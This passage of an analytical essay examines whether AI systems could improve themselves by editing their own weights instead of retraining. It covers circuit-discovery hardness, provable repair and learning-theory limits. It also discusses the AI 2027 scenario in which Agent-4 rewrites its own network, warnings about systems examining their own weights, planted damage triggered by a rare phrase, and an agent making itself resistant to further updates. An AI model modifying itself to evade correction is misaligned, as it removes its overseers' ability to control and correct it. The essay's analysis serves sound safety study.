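Hand-coding works for addition because anyone can write down the rules. It also works for a list of facts, as *MLPs are Hebbians* shows. People can recognise a squirrel in a photograph or judge whether an essay is persuasive, and they can grade examples of both, but they can't describe the steps precisely enough to compile. *Tracr* says that nobody is ever likely to compile a full language model with its compiler. Gradient descent avoids the problem because it learns from examples or grades and doesn't need a description of the steps.

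Better tools for reading weights could help. If one network already has a skill, an editor might use parameter decomposition to work out the algorithm behind it, then write that algorithm into another network. But someone would still have to train the first network, and the editor would still have to decipher it.

### What an editor can work out for itself

Without new data, an editor can write only what it can derive from the network and from its own knowledge. Information theory makes this precise. Let X be a fact that the editor doesn't know, such as the result of an election held after the network was trained. Let W be the current weights and W′ the weights after an edit that uses only W and some random numbers unrelated to X. Then

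I(X; W′) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. No calculation on the old weights can make them reveal more about the election. An editor that has read the news can write in the result, but the news is new data.

The inequality treats anything that follows from the existing weights as already known, however hard it is to work out. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it a poor guide to learning. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so by the standard measures of information AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet it played better than any human, and its weights took up a lot of space.

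They propose a measure that depends on how much computing time the learner has. For a time limit T, consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that time, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E denotes an average. The first term of the minimum is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the learner can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the amount that still looks random to that learner.

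Computation can increase either quantity. A cryptographic random-number generator turns a short seed into a long string of digits. By the ordinary measure, the string contains no more information than the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that almost all of the string looks random to a learner restricted to polynomial time, and that the string has almost no structure for such a learner to learn. A simulation can also produce patterns worth learning. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, and shapes emerge that move and collide in predictable ways. A learner without enough time to simulate every square can still learn how these shapes behave, even though they aren't part of the rules.

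The proven part of this argument is modest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if certain cryptographic functions exist, some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. They acknowledge that logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth they see in some natural data. Epiplexity also measures how much structure the data contain, not whether that structure helps with a given task.

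Still, the reply corrects an overly strict reading of the information argument. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris needs no new data to infer that visitors pay in euros. An editor could work out that consequence and write it into the weights, so that the model no longer has to derive it. The result of a slow proof could be stored the same way, so that the model can retrieve it without repeating the proof.

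Self-play also needs a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones. The rules of a board game determine who won, and a known answer determines whether a solution to a GSM8K problem is right. Without such a check, more computing power can produce more candidate edits but can't show which are improvements.

### The search for the smallest circuit

Understanding a network before editing it may require an enormous search. For example, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 neurons out of 1,000. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any algorithm can avoid searching through so many possibilities.

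One of their problems takes a network, a single input and a number u, and asks for a circuit of at most u neurons that by itself gives the network's output on that input. They prove that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. A method that solved an NP-hard problem in polynomial time would also lead to fast solutions for many scheduling, routing and logic problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. The problem is still hard when the network is shallower. In many versions, even getting reliably close to the smallest circuit is hard. Some versions become harder still when the circuit has to match the network on every possible input.

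These results concern the smallest circuit in the worst case, and an editor may be able to use a larger one. Adolfi and colleagues show that a less demanding goal is achievable, which is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. For a single input, the editor can put the neurons in any order and switch off the first half, then switch off more if the behaviour survives or restore some if it doesn't. Repeated halving finds a point where the behaviour survives but switching off the next neuron breaks it. This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The resulting circuit may contain many neurons that it doesn't need.

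Practical methods also find circuits that may not be the smallest possible. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that infers connections between neurons from their activations, using computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines. This doesn't contradict the hardness proofs, because the method doesn't guarantee a minimal circuit.

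Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis, arguing that researchers know too little about real networks to assume they are easier than the worst case. They also think existing methods give unreliable results because the problem is hard. But many successful edits never identify a circuit. ROME can edit a fact at layers where tracing finds little sign of it, and researchers used reinforcement learning to find 13 useful numbers without knowing which neurons they affected. The difficulty of finding minimal circuits therefore limits how fully an editor can explain a network more than how well it can change one.

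### Checking an edit on every input

Guaranteeing that an edit does no harm anywhere is hard for a similar reason, because a small network can contain a difficult logic puzzle. Suppose the inputs a, b and c are each 0 or 1. The neuron

max(0, c − a − b)

is 1 only when the condition "a or b or not c" is false. An editor can build one such neuron for each condition in a long list, and a final neuron that computes 1 minus the sum of the others, with negative results set to zero. The final neuron outputs 1 if some choice of inputs satisfies every condition at once. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-hard problem, so deciding whether this two-layer network can ever output 1 is just as hard.

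Most edits will not contain a hidden puzzle like this, but a language model also has too many possible inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A retrained network is no easier to check.

Average damage takes much less work to measure. If an edit spoils a share p of the answers, the chance that n random questions miss all the damage is (1 − p)ⁿ. With one spoiled answer in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 questions includes at least one about 95 per cent of the time. Small improvements take more questions to confirm. If a model gets about half its answers right and the results before and after the edit are independent, it takes roughly 5,000 questions to tell a two-percentage-point gain from chance. This helps explain why GPT-6 Astra sometimes kept a small model's original weights when it couldn't confirm that a change helped.

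Random testing works well only when the test questions resemble the ones the model will get in use. It is very unlikely to find damage that appears only after one rare phrase, which someone could plant on purpose. It can also miss damage when the editing procedure has learned to do well on the test itself.

### Repair by linear programming

An editor can guarantee an edit's results on a limited set of inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, start from a list of inputs and the outputs the network should give, then look for the smallest change to one layer that satisfies the whole list. If the list includes old answers to preserve as well as errors to correct, this is the problem of learning without forgetting, limited to the listed cases.

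In an ordinary network, even this one-layer problem is NP-hard. Changing a weight alters how strongly neurons respond, but it also changes which neurons switch on, so the output doesn't follow a straight line as the weight changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by making two copies of the network's weights. One copy stays fixed and decides which neurons are on. The other calculates the values, and the editor changes one layer of it by Δ. The output for an input x is then exactly

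N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ

where Jₓ is the rate at which the output changes with each weight in the layer. Requirements on the output become linear inequalities in Δ. Linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a quantity under linear inequalities, can solve them in polynomial time.

Their worked example is a small network that outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repaired outputs should lie between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. Three numbers in the first layer affect these outputs, and the requirements on them are

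−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₁ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₁ + 1.5Δ₂ + Δ₃ ≤ 0

The solution with the smallest sum of absolute changes is Δ₁ = 0.6, Δ₂ = 1.13 and Δ₃ = 0, which brings the outputs to −0.8 and −0.2. If the inequalities had no solution, solving the program would prove it. Gradient descent can't prove that no solution exists, because a run can fail just because its settings were wrong.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on SqueezeNet, an image-recognition network with 727,626 weights. They used 752 difficult photographs, of which the network had classified 18.6 per cent correctly. Of the ten layers they tried, the method found a complete repair in seven, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the remaining one. The table compares the repair that caused the least damage with two runs of ordinary fine-tuning, which also corrected every photograph.

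| Method | Time | Accuracy lost on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, best layer | 8 minutes | 5.3 points |
| Fine-tuning, first setting | 82 minutes | 15.4 points |
| Fine-tuning, second setting | 153 minutes | 13.4 points |

The time given for provable repair is for the best layer only, and repairing all ten layers in turn took more than four hours. Fine-tuning succeeded on all 752 photographs, which is evidence that an ordinary search can find an edit even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Exact methods for ordinary networks have been less successful. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier method by Goldberger and others repaired only three inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network after running for several days.

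Their own method repaired the same kind of network for infinitely many inputs. Neurons that set negative values to zero divide a network's input space into regions where the network is linear, so correct outputs at a region's corners guarantee correct outputs throughout it. The researchers repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the input space where the network broke a safety rule, which took 21 seconds in total. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 similar errors outside those slices and preserved all 5,466 correct answers in a separate test. The approach is harder to use with more input dimensions because the number of regions can grow exponentially.

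A network repaired with this guarantee is no longer an ordinary one, because it needs both the unedited and the edited weights whenever it runs. A proof that no repair exists also covers only the chosen layer of this two-copy network. Unless that layer is the final one, changing the same weights in the original network might still work, because it could switch different neurons on. Changing several layers together might also work.

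Large language models would make the calculation much bigger. Requiring the right class to beat eight others for each of 752 photographs gives 6,016 inequalities. Applying that many inequalities to the 59 million weights of one feed-forward matrix in Llama-3-8B would produce a table of coefficients that takes up about 1.4 terabytes at 32 bits per entry. Better algorithms might avoid storing the whole table, and the method doesn't need to edit every weight in the matrix.

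A faster solver would still protect only the inputs on the list. SqueezeNet lost five points of accuracy on ordinary photographs even though its repair was the smallest possible for that layer. Someone could add those photographs to the list, but they would then need to know which other inputs matter and what the right answers are.

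## Self-improvement by editing instead of retraining

An AI system that became good at editing weights could improve itself by editing its own. Researchers discussed this kind of self-improvement long before modern language models existed, but they had a different kind of AI in mind.

### The seed AI

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand and modify itself. Its central feature is recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next. Yudkowsky contrasted this with human culture, where knowledge builds on earlier knowledge but the brains that produce it stay roughly the same.

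He expected a slow start. A weak AI would understand only small pieces of itself, so it would begin with parts whose performance is easy to measure, using metrics supplied by its programmers. Larger redesigns would come later, and he thought a designer had an advantage over evolution in making them. Evolution accumulates changes that help one at a time, but it almost never produces two changes that help together and do harm separately. The genetic code, for example, has 64 three-letter codons for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving a spare codon a new meaning would allow new proteins, but it would also corrupt every gene that already uses that codon. A designer could change the codon's meaning and rewrite all those genes at the same time.

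Trained networks don't fit this picture well. Yudkowsky imagined programmers building an AI from parts with known purposes and enabling it to perceive code as directly as humans see. Gradient descent produces weights that nobody planned or labeled, and a language model answering a question receives text as input, not its own weights. Networks also have a version of the codon problem, since changing an early layer's encoding means correcting every matrix that takes it as input.

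In other ways, networks suit self-editing better than brains do. Software can copy a network exactly, record all its activations and undo any change.

Yudkowsky's text is better evidence of where the idea came from than of his later views, because he wrote in a 2006 mailing-list reply that many of his opinions had changed since 2002.

### The case for rewriting circuits

The modern argument starts from automated interpretability, which uses AI to work out what the parts of a network do. An AI that could do this might examine millions of its own small circuits and tune each one, a repetitive job that suits software better than people. More ambitiously, it might replace parts of its network with ordinary code.

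*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, an essay warning against such work, describes the ambitious version. An AI that understood its own weights could write down the algorithms they carry out, replace parts of the network with them, and then improve the algorithms directly. It would not need the supercomputer that trained it, so shortages of training data or computing power would not hold it back. The essay recommends that AI companies never let a system examine its own weights.

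The argument assumes that someone can translate a network into algorithms. The best decomposition of a small language model so far loses a good deal of what the model learned. The essay also acknowledges that the extracted algorithms might not run efficiently on available hardware. Graphics processors are extremely fast at multiplying matrices, so a readable program could be slower than the network it replaced.

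AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 that imagines AI development month by month, includes a system that does this. In one of its two endings, an AI called Agent-4 comes to understand its own network in November 2027 and rewrites much of it as long but readable code. The result, Agent-5, is smarter and faster. The scenario suggests four steps:

1. Run huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks to explain how they work.
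2. Use the explanations to find more efficient algorithms for the same tasks.
3. Find out which techniques still work on larger networks.
4. Apply those techniques to Agent-4.

In the scenario, this kind of detailed interpretability is too hard for Agent-3. Its successor, Agent-4, has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed. So AI systems have already taken over most AI research by ordinary means before one of them rewrites itself.

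AI 2027 gives two reasons why understanding a network would make it more capable. One is that gradient descent is a local search, so it can miss improvements that require a large change. Suppose two changes, with strengths a and b between 0 and 1, alter a model's score by

3ab − a − b

At full strength, either change alone lowers the score by 1, but both together raise it by 1. Gradient descent starts with the two strengths, a and b, at zero and leaves them there, because increasing either one from there lowers the score. An editor that knew the formula for the score would set both to 1.

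This is the advantage Yudkowsky thought designers had over evolution, but it is probably smaller here. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, and a large network gives it billions of other directions to move in. Nobody knows how much performance gradient descent misses. In the contest to build the smallest network that can add numbers, hand-coded entries are ahead, but trained ones have been catching up.

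The other reason is that language models often learn a patchwork of special rules where a general algorithm exists. For example, they are much worse at arithmetic than a calculator. An editor could build an exact calculator into the weights, which would be mainly useful because it would be faster than calling an outside one. Hand-coded adders show that the module itself is feasible, but the rest of the network would also have to send it the right numbers and use its answers. AI 2027 suggests that more complicated mental operations may also have undiscovered general forms, which would matter far more, but this is speculation.

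### Tuning a million circuits

The proposal to tune circuits one by one has a problem with measurement. Suppose that tuning a million circuits would raise a model's test score by ten percentage points in total, or a hundred-thousandth of a point each. Detecting a two-point gain takes roughly 5,000 questions, and the number grows with the square of how small the gain is. Detecting the effect of one circuit would take

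5,000 × (2 / 0.00001)² = 200 trillion

questions. Comparing the model's answers to the same questions before and after each change would reduce this number, as would measuring probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. Even so, an editor could not afford to test each small change on the whole model. It would need a separate measure of how well each circuit does its job, or a way to assess many changes together.

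Gradient descent uses one batch of examples to calculate how the error would change with each weight, which takes about three times as much computation as running the model. Training is therefore hard to improve on for small, independent adjustments. Understanding how the network works is more likely to help with large changes to several parts at once, because the gradient doesn't measure their combined benefit.

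### Does understanding a network take a larger network?

Some critics argue that a network can't understand itself well enough to improve itself by editing its own weights. Superposition packs many features into the same neurons, so a network that represented all of them separately would have to be larger than the original. Understanding that larger network would require an even larger one, and so on without end.

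The argument holds for a self-model stored entirely in a network's own weights. In memorisation experiments, networks stored fewer than four bits per weight, but a weight typically takes up 16 bits, so a network couldn't memorise all its own weights, let alone an explanation of them.

An AI system can edit a network without holding all of it in memory at once. It can study one part at a time, keep its notes in files and leave the numerical work to other software. Programmers similarly maintain programs that they could never recite, and a compiler can translate its own source code. If writing out each weight of an eight-billion-weight model took three tokens, the full list would fill 24,000 windows of a million tokens each, but reading it wouldn't require a larger network. In practice, the editor would read summaries made by tools such as parameter decomposition.

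Working on one part at a time has a different weakness, which is that the parts interact. The 10,000 pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found in a small language model form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. Some combinations of pieces that looked unimportant could badly damage the output. No editor could study every combination, but it can test a change on a copy of the network and discard the copy if the change fails. The difficulty is therefore the amount of searching and testing required, not a logical barrier.

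A related claim is that a network must give up some capability to be able to model itself, because dense superposition makes a network both more capable and harder to read. Weight-sparse networks are easier to interpret but need far more computing power, which is some evidence for a trade-off between interpretability and computing power. It is little evidence of how well an editor with outside memory and better tools could read a dense network.

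When a system experiments on copies of itself, "self-improvement" in practice means building a successor. The working system stays the same while it edits and tests a copy, and the copy replaces it only afterwards.

### Correcting a fault with perfect understanding

Suppose an editor knows what every part of a network does and which inputs use it, but has only ordinary computing power and no special knowledge of the world. Any limits this editor faces would not come from a poor understanding of the network. No such editor exists, but results from weaker editors suggest what it could do.

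Correcting an outdated fact would become much easier. The editor would have every key that leads to the fact, including those for translations and reversed questions, so it wouldn't have to estimate them from samples. It could also identify keys shared by two names and avoid editing there. The same information would help fix a faulty procedure, such as the bracket-counting circuit that fails on very long lists. An editor might replace the circuit's averaging with a method that works for longer lists.

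In a matrix that stores many facts, some interference would remain unless the editor added neurons or changed the keys. Even with perfect knowledge of the weights, the editor could not determine from them which address to give a former prime minister, or what else should change if an invented fact were true. It also couldn't check every possible prompt.

Editing has its clearest advantage in self-improvement. A ROME edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor, so even a correction that needed 200 edits to cover its consequences would take less than seven minutes. An editor with full information could also make more precise changes than training on a few examples, though current editors don't always do so. In the emoticon experiment, fine-tuning on 947 examples caused less disturbance than an edit by hand.

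### Releasing an ability that is already there

A model may be able to carry out each step of a task but not use the steps at the right time. The 13-number edit that improved Qwen2.5-7B at mathematics probably worked mostly by changing how the model used abilities it already had. An editor that understood the network could see which abilities the model had and what kept it from using them.

The editor would then have to write a rule for when to use each one, a decision that Venhoff and colleagues left to a trained reasoning model. An editor with perfect understanding might copy the decision process from such a model. If no such model were available, the editor would have to work out for itself when it helps to check a result or abandon an approach, which might require practice problems.

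Editing could save a lot of computing power here. If the editor could calculate the 13 numbers directly, confirming the improvement with 5,000 questions before the edit and 5,000 after it would take 10,000 attempts, compared with 90,000 for a single training run. Both approaches produce a small file that engineers can apply or remove immediately, so editing would save computing power only in finding the numbers.

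A model has a limited supply of hidden abilities. Once an edit has released most of them, there is less for another edit of the same kind to release. A system that improved itself only this way would eventually stop improving unless something else gave it new abilities.

### Adding a skill that needs new experience

Suppose a model has to learn to find faults in welds from X-ray images, and neither the model nor the editor has seen any such images. An editor with perfect knowledge of the weights would know which existing features, such as edges and textures, the new skill could reuse, and where to store the skill without overwriting something else. The editor still wouldn't know what a faulty weld looks like, because the weights contain no information about that.

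The editor therefore has to collect images and find out which welds failed. This takes an editor as long as it takes a training procedure, and it may take up most of the total time if failed welds can only be identified by testing them to destruction.

Whether editing can replace retraining depends on whether the skill has a short description. For example, if all faulty welds shared a simple pattern, the editor might recognise it from a few images and write a detector directly into the weights, which could take far less data than training. If the differences between faulty and sound welds were too subtle or varied to describe, the editor would have to fit many weights to many images, and gradient descent is the standard way to do that. For some skills, self-play like AlphaZero's can replace outside data, but it still takes a lot of computation.

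For skills that are hard to describe, editing saves little compute or time compared with retraining, but it may be more precise. Lin and colleagues used only usage counts to choose which memory slots to train, and an editor with information about what every slot does could choose better. The editor might also add neurons for the new skill and let gradient descent set their weights.

### When an editor becomes a training procedure

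The editor in the weld example gathers data, proposes a change, tests it, keeps it if it helps and starts again. Training works in much the same way. Reinforcement learning generates attempts, grades them and adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. When GPT-6 Astra edited a smaller model, it also used graded practice questions to choose among candidate changes.

The main remaining difference is where each proposed change comes from. Yudkowsky describes evolution as design-and-test with zero intelligence in the design. Random mutation of a network likewise uses no knowledge of it, while gradient descent uses the local slope of the error, and a capable editor would use knowledge of what the parts do and how they fit together. The more knowledge a procedure uses, the fewer attempts it should need for each useful change. For example, someone who writes a network that adds numbers by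 hand needs tests only to confirm that it works.

A system that edits its own weights will not gain much if it mostly guesses at edits and tests them. Yudkowsky expected an early stage of self-improvement to behave like a search through possible moves in a game, where each further improvement requires exponentially more computing power. The system can get past that stage only if it understands its weights well enough to narrow the search.

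A requirement to preserve old behaviour doesn't clearly separate editing from retraining either. Training can include examples of what to keep, and the list of behaviours an edit is meant to protect can be wrong. Both also face the same limits on capacity, data and testing.

### Whether an edited system can still learn

An agent that changes itself to perform better now might become worse at learning later. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses learning theory to examine this problem for an agent that can change its learning algorithm, its way of representing data, its architecture, its hardware and the rule it uses to approve changes.

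By their standard, an agent can learn if, given enough examples, it will very probably come close to the lowest error its available functions allow, whatever the source of the data. Whether an agent meets this standard depends on the capacity of its set of functions. Capacity is often measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the set can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible way.

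One of their examples is an agent that classifies points on a line with a polynomial and raises the polynomial's degree by one whenever that improves the fit to the data it has. A polynomial of degree nine can match any yes-or-no labels on ten different points, even random ones, so a perfect match gives no reason to expect good results on new points. If the agent keeps raising the degree without limit, no fixed number of examples will be enough to ensure good results on new points for every possible source of data.

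Wang and colleagues prove that the learning guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the set of all functions the agent could reach has bounded capacity. Limiting each version's capacity separately isn't enough. For example, a version that can compute only one function has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent free to switch among all such versions could match any labels.

To keep an agent within the boundary, they propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new version must stay below a capacity limit set by the amount of data, and its error on a separate validation set must satisfy

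new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is the largest likely difference between a measured error and the true one, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. Both measurements could be off by ε, so the rule subtracts it twice. Every accepted change then very probably lowers the true error by at least τ. With a fixed capacity limit, this also caps the number of changes. If the error starts at 40 per cent and can't go below 30, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most ten changes. Wang and colleagues note that the capacity limit can rise as more data arrive, so improvement can continue, but only as fast as the data allow.

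In their experiments, an agent with a capacity limit reached a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for one without a limit.

Editing the weights of a fixed-size network can't cross this boundary. Every edited version computes a function that the network can compute with some setting of its weights, and the set of those functions has finite capacity. Adding neurons, memory or outside tools without limit could cross it.

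Large models have so much capacity, though, that the guarantee requires more data than anyone has. They often generalise well anyway. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that repeated increases in capacity add up to a risk that ordinary training doesn't have. Their theorem shows that no guarantee can cover every possible source of data when capacity is unbounded, but an agent could still generalise well on the data it meets. The theorem also assumes that all the data come from one unchanging source, which may not be true of an agent that keeps taking on new kinds of work.

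The same kind of reasoning gives small edits an advantage in testing. The calculation below uses a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, and does not come from Wang and colleagues. Suppose that an edit takes B bits to write down, so that there are 2ᴮ possible edits. To make it very likely that every possible edit has a test score within ε of its true score, it is enough to have

n = [B ln 2 + ln(2/δ)] / (2ε²)

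independent test questions, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The table uses an ε of five percentage points, a δ of 5 per cent and 16 bits per number.

| Size of edit | Test questions that are enough |
|---|---|
| 13 numbers | 30,000 |
| 196 numbers | 440,000 |
| All 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B | 17 trillion |

With 30,000 questions, an editor could search through edits defined by 13 numbers, reusing the same questions throughout, and the final score would still be reliable however long the search took. An editor that could change every weight would have no useful guarantee of this kind. It could still test its finished edit on new questions, and about 740 of them would measure that one edit's score just as accurately. The advantage of small edits matters most when new test questions are hard to get.

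*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the concern about learning to human control. People correct an AI system with a limited number of examples and judgements, so their corrections would stop working if the system's changes to itself made it unable to generalise from so few. The same argument applies to an agent that improves its performance by making itself resistant to further updates.

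### How AI contributes to AI development now

Current AI systems help to build their successors mainly by writing code and running experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude model wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a system designing and developing its successor without human help, and says that AI has not reached this point. This would not require the system to understand or edit its own weights.

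One of Anthropic's regular tests resembles the early stage that Yudkowsky described, with a small component and a clear measure of success. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by an average of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Faster training code lets a company run more experiments, but the model still gets its weights from training.

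In another project, Claude-based agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They designed their own experiments and closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

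Anthropic says that choosing goals is still the main weakness. As a partial test of judgement, it deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, then asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time. Because the test covered only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, it doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general.

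Direct editing has also made a model measurably more capable. GPT-6 Astra improved a small model's mathematics by rewriting one column of a matrix. But the model was far smaller than Astra, and such a small change probably released or redirected abilities the model already had.
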